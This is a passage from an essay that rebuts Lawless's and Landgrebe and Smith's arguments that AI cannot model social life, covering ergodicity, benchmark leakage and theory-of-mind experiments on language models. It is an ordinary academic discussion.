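The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The equation is a rule of probability that holds for any sequence. If the tokens were independent, the product would reduce to ∏ p(xᵢ). If Lawless were right, a model would work this way and produce words with the right frequencies but in no sensible order.

Suppose that every Friday Ann asks Ben whether he is coming to the pub, and he says yes half the time. After a yes, she says "great" nine times in ten and "pity" once. After a no, she says "pity" nine times in ten and "great" once. A researcher could give each of them a questionnaire about their own half of the conversation, or read the transcripts.

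| Ben, then Ann | Best guess from separate questionnaires | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, great | 25% | 45% |
| Yes, pity | 25% | 5% |
| No, great | 25% | 5% |
| No, pity | 25% | 45% |

The questionnaires show only that Ben says yes half the time and Ann says "great" half the time. The transcripts also show that the two remarks share about 0.53 bits of mutual information. The same method works for more complex dependencies, including the lamp with two switches, because the third item's factor is conditional on both earlier items.

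Landgrebe and Smith (2023), who are critics of language models, describe them in much this way in *Why machines do not understand*. They write that such a model relates positions within a text, estimates the joint distribution of the symbols and extends a sequence one symbol at a time. They deny that this amounts to understanding, but they don't claim that the symbols are independent.

Treating documents as independent does lose some information. If a threatening letter is in one file and the reply in another, the model can connect them only through clues in the texts, such as names and dates. A model can also take only a limited length of earlier text into account. These limits matter to anyone reconstructing a feud from scattered archives, but the loss is much smaller than the one Lawless describes.

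His claim about separable parts rests on an ambiguity in the word "tensor". In quantum mechanics, two systems are separable when their joint state is a *tensor product*, with one factor for each system. In machine learning, a tensor is any array of numbers, and physicists write entangled states as arrays of numbers too. The table for the couple who take turns with the baby has ½ in two opposite corners and 0 in the other two. If a two-by-two table comes from multiplying two separate lists, the product of the numbers on one diagonal equals the product on the other. Here the products are ¼ and 0, so the table is not separable, but it is still a tensor in the machine-learning sense.

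In *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams*, Lawless also gives a car as an example of a system with independent parts, since a driver can replace a broken part and drive on. But replaceable parts can still depend on one another, since an engine stops when its fuel pump fails.

The remaining claim is that nobody can disentangle an interaction. Even if this is true, it concerns how to divide the credit among the members of a team, which isn't necessary for predicting what they will achieve together. A restaurant's regular customer can be confident of a good dinner without knowing how much of it is due to the chef or the head waiter.

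### What a transcript leaves out

Transcripts are still a poor record of social life. A transcript shows that a husband said "fine", but not that he said it through gritted teeth. It also leaves out who rolled her eyes, what happened at breakfast, and what both people know so well that neither mentions it. Many interactions leave no record, and those that do are not a representative sample, since people write down court hearings and film scripts more often than family arguments. Sound and video recordings capture tone and facial expressions, but not what happened earlier or what people leave unsaid.

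Lawless puts the loss much higher. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* claims that words are only 7 percent of what people communicate to each other. This figure usually comes from the psychologist Albert Mehrabian's 1960s experiments on how listeners judge a speaker's feelings when the words conflict with the tone or face. It can't be right for communication in general, because a viewer could then follow 93 percent of a foreign-language film without subtitles.

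Lawless's 2026 review has a better example, taken from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. "Water!" can be an exclamation, an order, a request or an answer, depending on the situation. This is a good reason not to study words one at a time, but a transcript often includes enough of the situation to settle the meaning. "Water!" means one thing after "What would you like to drink?" and another after "What's that coming through the ceiling?", and a language model's conditional probabilities can reflect the difference.

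In their 2023 reply to the philosopher Anders Søgaard, Landgrebe and Smith argue that text suffers a deeper loss, because a sentence gets its meaning from what a speaker intends by it. They say that writing preserves only a trace of this intention in the way the words connect, and that only a human reader can recover the rest. Søgaard had argued that machines capture a kind of meaning from the relations between words and could learn to connect words to things through sensors. Whether that counts as understanding has long been disputed, but a model meant for prediction needs only a trace that is informative enough. A human reader of an old letter also has only the trace and a general knowledge of how people behave.

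Records of what people did also don't show what they would do if somebody intervened, and this gap is harder to fill. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. Similarly, call centre transcripts might show that customers calm down after an apology. The apology may calm them, or staff may apologise mainly to customers who are already calming down. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that two things can be dependent because one causes the other or because something else causes both, and that only intervening on a true cause changes the outcome.

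*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the mathematical difference between causal models and language models. Both write a joint distribution as a product of factors, but a causal model conditions each variable on its direct causes, so an intervention that sets one variable changes only that variable's factor. A language model's factors follow the order of the words, so they are not guaranteed to stay the same after an intervention.

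This limit applies to learning from an archive. Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning about causes often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene. A chatbot in use has both, at least in principle, because it talks to many kinds of people, and everything it writes to them is an intervention whose results are their answers.

In the same 2026 review, Lawless infers that interdependence could provide the means to defeat a malicious AI, because AI systems and their data are separable. His premises fail, so they do not support this conclusion. Even if they were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the outcome of such a contest would also depend on what else the AI could do. Lawless also usually limits his claim to AI "as presently constituted", the phrase used in the conference abstract, so the argument would at most establish a limit on present AI.

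### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith claim that machines can never learn to model social life. They started with conversation, arguing in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that a machine must be able to hold a human dialogue to have general intelligence, and that machine learning could not be extended to do this except in highly restricted contexts.

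In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) turned this into a general argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. The book came out a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes. Landgrebe and Smith kept the core argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it in a preprint, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

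In outline, the argument is that a computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system, no computer, however fast, can reproduce that system's behaviour. Human beings and their social surroundings are complex systems, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, so machines will never master language or social life.

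Everything depends on what makes a system complex. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the book's seven criteria in a review for the journal *Dialectica*, *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023):

- **Change and evolution.** The boundaries of the system shift, and new kinds of element and interaction appear, as when a town acquires trades that did not exist before.
- **Element-dependent interactions.** Different elements play different roles, which can change over time.
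- **Force overlay.** All four basic forces of physics are at work together.
- **Non-ergodicity.** Averages over the system's possible states don't predict the path it will take.
- **Drivenness.** A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- **Context-dependence.** The border between the system and its environment keeps moving.
- **Chaos.** Small differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

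Most of these describe a society quite well. Force overlay seems to add little, since all four forces also act in a brick. In the 2026 preprint, Landgrebe and Smith call all organisms and all of inanimate nature "complex", which makes the argument very broad. If nobody can adequately model anything in nature, "adequately" must mean a stricter standard than engineers and doctors need.

According to *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), physicists call a system complex when nobody can infer its features from those of its components, as with an anthill or a flock of birds. Many scientists who study such systems take this as a reason to model the interactions between components rather than give up on modelling.

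### A gamble that grows on average and ruins its players

Landgrebe and Smith base the formal part of their case on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long enough history equals the average over all possible histories at one moment. They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

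Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a single player who gets equal numbers of heads and tails gains a factor of 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. The growth factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. For a player who starts with $100, the two averages soon part company:

| Rounds | Average over all possible histories | Player with half heads, half tails |
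|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, about 86% of players have lost money, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average. If someone recommended the gamble because of its average return, most people who took the advice would lose money. Likewise, a social policy that raises average income can leave most families poorer.

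But the gamble is easy to model. A machine with records of a few hundred rounds could work out both multipliers and the odds, and then calculate either column of the table. So a non-ergodic process can still be fully modelled. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack regular, recurrent patterns. That claim is separate from non-ergodicity, and it is doubtful for social life as a whole. Rush hours, greetings, school terms and quarrels over money all recur, though stock-market crashes and revolutions may not follow such patterns.

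Their everyday example has the same weakness. They write that the particles in an idealised bottle of water at rest behave ergodically and stop doing so when somebody heats or shakes the bottle, but engineers model heated water well enough to design boilers.

### When the world differs from the training data

The link to machine learning goes through the way developers judge a model. They measure its average error on n examples:

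R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Developers use this average to estimate future error. The estimate is reliable if future examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the model is used on cases that the training data did not cover, a small past error does not guarantee a small future one. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this always happens with human behaviour, because people and their environment are non-ergodic.

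The problem is real. Schölkopf and colleagues mention a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was less accurate in clinics in Thailand because of socio-economic conditions there, and they note that people's preferences change over time. In social life, using a model can itself cause the change. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities relied on them for control. Similarly, a bank that lends to people who pay their phone bills early will soon have many applicants who pay early but are no more reliable than before. This is an example of interdependence, and it supports Landgrebe and Smith better than the gamble does.

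Still, non-ergodicity does not imply a changed distribution, and the gamble is a counterexample. It is non-ergodic in wealth, but the rule is the same in round 1,000 as in round 1, so a model that learned the rule early would stay accurate forever. The important questions are whether the rules of social life change, how fast, and whether a model can keep up by learning from new data or from recent events that a user describes.

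A model may also succeed in new conditions without any guarantee that it will. A driver who learned in one city has no proof that the roads in the next will be similar, but usually manages. Maximilian Nickel, a researcher at Meta, makes a more careful claim in *Epistemic limits of passive data collection in complex social systems*. He argues that modern AI systems often rely on tasks and ways of collecting data that violate the assumptions that make a test valid. His conclusion is about what developers can know about a model from testing it on data passively collected from a complex social system. The model might work well there even if nobody had good grounds to say so in advance, and it might also fail without warning.

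### Two replies from mathematics and physics

Defenders of AGI sometimes answer that neural networks can represent practically anything. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as desired, provided the units' response to their input is not polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can match it.

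Landgrebe and Smith make three points in reply. First, the theorem guarantees that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them. Second, it covers fixed functions on limited domains, whereas social life is open and shifting. Third, it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they deny. They are right that the theorem does not show that a machine can learn social life. But the case for AI need not rest on the theorem alone, and the theorem's limits don't prove that machines can't learn it. The third point is also weaker than it looks. A friend may react differently to the same joke on Monday and Tuesday, but the reaction may be a quite stable function of the joke and what happened in between. A model that takes the history as part of its input can allow for this.

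The other reply comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what people now call the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer, perhaps a quantum computer, could simulate one.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They object that the principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and for the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody has these or could measure them. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment.

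The point about measurement is hard to dispute, but it concerns what can be done in practice. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that simulation "in principle" is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at their own university, had already made this objection to their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He argues that they show only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible, and that they don't prove that no other kind of theory could succeed. Smith had come close to granting this in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), where he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of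 calculus. That is a very high bar, but the invention of calculus shows that revolutions in mathematics can happen.

The remark about a single path seems irrelevant, because every human being is also a single path and no human can forecast an open environment. A simulated person who could chat, bargain and take offence would be an artificial intelligence even if it could not predict next year's election.

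### Rough models and new hurricanes

In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith accepted that science can model complex systems partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They counted language models among these partial models because they produce mostly correct syntax, and even called them very effective in software engineering if somebody carefully reviews the output. In 2023, they had likened what a machine can achieve to a weather forecast, which is a partial emulation of the weather.

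This concession matters a great deal because every useful model is partial and serves a limited purpose. It leaves open which social purposes a partial model can serve. The 2019 paper's answer was that machines could manage dialogue only in highly restricted contexts, but chatbots now converse with the public on almost any subject. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have come close to what Alan Turing would have accepted as adequate proof of machine intelligence. Its argument is conceptual, not experimental, and Landgrebe and Smith would reply that fluent talk is not mastery. But the range of what machines can do has grown since 2019 in ways their theory did not predict.

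Simon's main objections rest on the point that a model can be useful without being perfect. He reads Landgrebe and Smith as arguing that human intelligence involves coping with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, and that a machine could cope with them only by modelling them adequately. He doubts that people themselves meet such a demanding standard. People get through hurricanes without understanding them perfectly, and computer models, though flawed, are arguably the best tools they have for doing so. If rough approximations are enough for coping, machines can use them too. If they aren't, people can't cope either, so coping is not a condition of human-level intelligence.

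He also doubts that good approximations are always out of reach. There is no general exact solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity, yet NASA has steered a spacecraft into one asteroid and brought back a sample from another. But people, unlike asteroids, can change their behavior when they learn what others predict they will do, so the example is weaker evidence that social life can be approximated well.

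The rest of the book's argument concerns copying the human brain. Simon distinguishes between copying a particular system and building another of the same kind. Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though they can't predict to the minute and the square mile when and where a hurricane now at sea will reach land. Similarly, complexity might rule out an exact copy of a particular person but still allow a new system with human-level intelligence. It may also be possible to simulate a convincing marriage without being able to predict whether a particular couple will divorce. Simon admits that nobody has yet shown that a system of this kind is possible.

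He adds that such a system might itself have to be complex in the full sense, but he sees no clear reason why a digital system could not be. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, arguably meets the criteria if they are applied inside the simulation. Neural networks show several of the features during training, when their parameters evolve and can get stuck in one region instead of moving through all of them, which is non-ergodic behaviour. He agrees with Landgrebe and Smith about the limits of the AI of 2023, but ends by saying that he is still afraid.

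More than eighteen authors contributed to a symposium on the book, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*, and Landgrebe and Smith replied to them in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* (2024). The 2026 preprint doesn't mention Simon, but one passage bears on his distinction. Landgrebe and Smith write that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, since intoxication or a partial disorder is enough to impair a brain. That shows how much a brain depends on its parts, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system needs the same parts, just as a petrol car needs a fuel line and an electric car doesn't.

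### Leaked benchmarks and better tests

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI systems' rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are unreliable evidence against their view, mainly because the questions and answers leak into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public sources. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Only this evidence of a leak supports the claim that scores were too high. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low.

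Leading models scored about 23% on a later benchmark built to limit leaks, while comparable models scored above 70% on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to leakage. They cite further evidence that some models could guess answer options that researchers had hidden, and a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect leaks. They also object to Chatbot Arena, where the public compares answers from two anonymous models, because some companies privately tested many versions there and published only the best result.

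They think such rankings measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user. That is a fair objection to using the rankings as a test of general intelligence, but the ability to persuade strangers has some relevance to whether machines can deal with people.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't show that machines lack ability. They predict that machines will fail if testers use material from non-ergodic processes, keep it out of training and constantly renew it. Their reason is that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long sentences that people type have never appeared anywhere before, and chatbots answer them. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean situations of a new *kind*. Testing that claim requires deciding before seeing the results what counts as new and what counts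 as coping. Otherwise critics can describe every success as one more partial model.

A test of Lawless's claim is easier to design. Researchers could record conversations after a model's training has ended and have the model estimate the probability of each reply, once with the real preceding remarks and once with remarks from a different conversation. If the model has learned nothing about how people respond to one another, the swap should make no difference. If it predicts replies better with the real remarks, the improvement in bits indicates how much of the dependence between remarks and replies it has captured. Lawless could still maintain that the essential part of an interaction leaves no trace in any record, but then no record could support his theory either.

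Researchers can test Landgrebe and Smith's theory by repeatedly giving a model new social material, such as forecasts of events after its training or negotiations between strangers, and plotting its accuracy against the age of its training data. The theory would gain support if accuracy collapsed whenever circumstances changed and fresh data did not restore it. A gradual decline that retraining repaired would count against the theory. People should take the same tests, because they too have only one history to learn from. If their accuracy fell as steeply as the model's, the changing world would be a limit on both people and machines, not on machines alone.

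## How well AI systems infer what a person believes and intends

Most of the evidence on whether machines can understand social interaction comes from tests that psychologists designed for children. These tests measure theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use those inferences to explain or predict their behavior.

### Who saw what

In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

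Sally last saw a marble in a basket. While she was away, Anne moved it to a box. Nobody told Sally, so she believes the marble is still in the basket and will look there. A child who says she will look in the box has reported where the marble is and ignored what Sally knows. Children learn to get this right between the ages of about four and six, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Sally's belief is false only because Anne moved the marble and Sally was away at the time, which makes the story a small example of a joint effect.

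In a second-order version, the question is what one person thinks another believes. While Anna watches, Ben puts the car keys in a drawer and goes outside. Anna moves the keys to her coat. Ben sees her do it through the window, but she doesn't notice him.

| | Where the keys are | Where Ben believes they are | Where Anna thinks Ben believes they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ben goes out | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
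| After Anna moves them | Coat | Coat | Drawer |

Ben's belief is now true, but Anna's belief about it is false. She will be surprised when he goes straight to her coat.

Predicting what particular people will do to one another requires inferring what they believe and intend, because people act on their beliefs, including their beliefs about each other. But this inference is not enough. If two people in a narrow corridor each expect the other to step aside, which of them does so also depends on what they want, their habits, and how each reacts to the other's first move.

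### The first round, 2023 and 2024

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, claimed that GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, handled false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the correct continuation, that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate.

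*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it contained chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A machine that solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails at 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers and not learned to multiply.

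For the 2024 version of his study, Kosinski had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used a wider set of tests in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B each test 15 times and compared the answers with those of 250 people. Almost all the people and models answered correctly on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining stories that involve things like misdirection.

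GPT-4 did worse than people only at spotting a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just bought new curtains and Lisa tells her they are horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was *more likely* that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it tended to say characters didn't know, whether or not they did. The original scores therefore understated GPT-4's ability and overstated LLaMA2-70B's.

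They also made changes like Ullman's to the stories. The GPT models did badly again, but the 757 people who took the same test also failed on half of the changes. People do have a theory of mind, so failing on an altered story is weaker evidence that a model lacks one than Ullman supposed.

### Knowing what Mary knows and predicting what she does

Models taking these tests mostly answer direct questions about what somebody believes. In ordinary life, a person has to notice without being asked that the belief matters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested these two abilities separately in *SimpleToM*. They had language models draft 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers approved in every respect. In one story, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested has to say whether Mary knows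 about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models and have updated the list through GPT-5, released in August 2025. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
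| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score far below 50% means that the model regularly answers from the facts of the story instead of from what the person knows, since guessing would score about 50%. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it reasoned about the neighbour's safety and gave the same wrong answer.

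The last column is harder to interpret because "reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given the mould. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do, so the wording probably doesn't fully explain the models' results.

Models scored much higher when Gu and colleagues placed the first question and the model's own answer to it before the other two questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o's score rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgment.

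Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models that fail to predict behaviour lack the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it unless something in the prompt calls for it. They tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B. Llama identified what the person in a story knew 99.4% of the time but predicted the person's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a solved question from the same family of stories raised it to 69.7%.

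Other kinds of help had mixed effects. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised Llama's score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judgment from 26.2% to 14.0%. On a different test, in which beliefs change over time, examples raised its score only from 19.7% to 32.6%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what these models can do. They don't claim that the models already had the knowledge, since the examples may have supplied some of it.

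The scores also depend heavily on the method. Gu and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at 88.1% for knowledge, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgment. Saxena and colleagues later used the same stories and got 26.2% for judgment, presumably because the two teams put the questions or scored the answers differently. Both teams found higher scores for knowledge than for behaviour or judgment, but a ten-point difference between two models from different papers is weak evidence that one is better.

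### Playing against someone who always plays rock

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that the usual tests of theory of mind measure the wrong thing. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind (predicting what someone will do) from "functional" theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to that person). Testers can assume that a person who predicts a move will also use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that testers can't assume this of language models.

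Their simplest experiment is a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure how well a model adapts by its regret, the points it misses compared with the best possible play:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is what the best player would score in round t, and rₜ is what the model scores. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best player always plays paper and scores 1 point per round. A player who mixes the three moves evenly averages 0, so their regret is 1 per round.

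| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| Simple program that keeps a table of past results | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 predicted rock almost every time but still played as if it could not predict the next move. The newer Llama-3 70B lost 0.24 points a round even when Riemer and colleagues told it its partner's actual next move. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a "knowing-doing gap".

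The last row reverses the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 is trained to work through a problem before it answers, and its distilled version, a smaller model trained on its output, played almost perfectly but predicted badly. The distilled model had more trouble when the partner reacted to its moves in tit-for-tat fashion, which is the more interesting case for interdependence. Its regret in rock, paper, scissors rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple program, though it beat the program in a game that rewards coordination.

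Riemer and colleagues tested open models that are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Their objection to the tests still holds, though, because a benchmark made up only of questions cannot show whether a model would act on its own answers. Their alternative is also limited. The program that keeps a table did very well, and nobody would say that it understands other minds. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what an agent achieves, not how it does so.

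### Making Olivia believe something

In a later experiment that required planning, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*) gave models a list of beliefs that characters in a simulated building should end up with. The models could move objects and send characters from room to room, but could not tell them anything. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model has to bring her in while the machine is there, send her out, and then move it. To make Ben wrong about what Olivia believes, it can show both of them the machine in the kitchen and then let only Olivia see it move.

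Slater and colleagues ran 600 such tasks in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding. For each task they also wrote a version in which the model only had to answer questions about a finished story. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, their counts give these success rates:

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
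| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Two older and smaller Claude models failed almost every acting task. Forty people who had passed two easy qualifying tasks did the acting tasks using a click-and-drag display. They did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worse than GPT-5, but their results varied less across settings than those of any capable model. Both the people and the models did better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

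Whether the prompt mentions beliefs may explain much of the gap between GPT-5's 80% and its 64.4% on predicting what people like Mary will do. Slater and colleagues' instructions name the beliefs that the model has to bring about, so they work like the reminder in Gu and colleagues' experiment. The story about the mouldy crisps doesn't mention any beliefs.

Unlike real people, the characters in the building never refuse an instruction or wonder why someone is sending them to the lobby. Tests with real people are rare. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) used recordings of teams at work. A language model and a person who had not seen the scene each wrote down what every team member believed, was committed to and was aiming for. A second language model then compared their notes with those of someone who had watched the video. The study found that the first model had "limited but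 measurable" ability to make these inferences. The standard of correctness was an observer's interpretation, which is about the best standard available without interrupting the team to ask.

### Pattern matching or a model of minds

One view is that language models pass these tests by recognising familiar kinds of story. On this view, they have learned from the many versions of Sally and Anne in their training data that the answer is usually the container the object was in first. The other view is that training has given them a usable representation of who knows what, and they work out their answers from it.

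The two views lead to different predictions about unfamiliar cases. Suppose a beekeeper, Rosa, marks a sick hive with a red flag, and a colleague moves the flag to another hive while Rosa is at lunch. Rosa always finds the hive by counting from the gate. A model that matches patterns should predict that she will go to the wrong hive, because in similar stories the person who was away gets it wrong. A model that represents what Rosa knows and how she knows it should predict that she will go to the right one. On the second view, a model's answers should also be consistent, so if it is wrong about what Rosa believes, it should make a matching error about where she will go.

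*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions with two sets of stories. In the first set, a character chooses between a box beside him and a basket about fifty steps away, each holding apples, oranges or both. In the second set, he is at a film festival and chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, each an action film, a romance or both. The two sets have the same logical structure, and each covers 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and facts.

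GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning in both sets. But its predictions in the two sets correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Muchovej and colleagues asked it to infer the character's beliefs and desires from his choice, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. GPT-4o also often inferred beliefs and desires that did not fit its own predictions of what people do.

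This is good evidence that GPT-4o had no single general model of minds, but it is not conclusive. Waiting 85 minutes longer for a film is more of a nuisance than walking fifty steps, so some difference between the two sets would be sensible. The version of GPT-4o tested also dates from May 2024. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers compared it with GPT-5 on a story in which a character should expect to find an object in a blue container. People who know where the object really is tend to let that knowledge affect their estimate of what the character believes, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 was nearly perfect and had no such bias. GPT-4o gave the blue container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in another.

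Slater and colleagues' results offer some evidence against the view that GPT-5 has a single model of minds. If it used the same representation to answer questions and to act, it should tend to fail both versions of a task or neither. Of the 440 false-belief tasks, it failed the questions on 102 and the action on 90. It failed both on 28 tasks, compared with about 21 expected if the failures were independent. Planning errors may explain some of the mismatch. Slater and colleagues say that their results do not show how similar GPT-5's process is to the human one.

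Researchers can also look inside the models. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. A head is a component that carries information from one part of a text to another, and these heads help the model distinguish what is true from what someone is said to believe. Strengthening the right head while the model was running steered its answers, so the heads seem to help produce those answers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes another mechanism, by which a model goes back to information from earlier in a story. Such findings are evidence against the idea that models only memorise stories. But the text in the *Mechanist* experiments states the belief outright, so they show how a model keeps track of a belief, not how it would infer one from what a person could see.

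The distinction between learning word patterns and understanding may also be less sharp. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* notes that some psychologists think children build their theory of mind partly from language, such as by hearing verbs like "think" and "know". If word statistics fully explained how people answer false-belief questions, this would suggest that exposure to language is in principle enough to develop the ability to answer them.

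### The second premise, one person at a time

Lawless and Sofge's second premise, that AI cannot model social interaction, can only be tested for a specific task. The premise has been false since GPT-4 at the latest if the task is to say what one person in a short story believes. But GPT-5 was wrong about a third of the time when it had to predict what that person would do and the question didn't mention beliefs, which is too often to be reliable. The reminder experiments suggest that a developer could reduce this weakness considerably with one extra question.

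These limits do not look permanent. On the same stories, the share of correct predictions about behaviour rose from 7.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.1% for o1-preview, though GPT-5, which is newer than o1-preview, did worse. All the models in these experiments now have successors, so the scores are a minimum for what AI can do.

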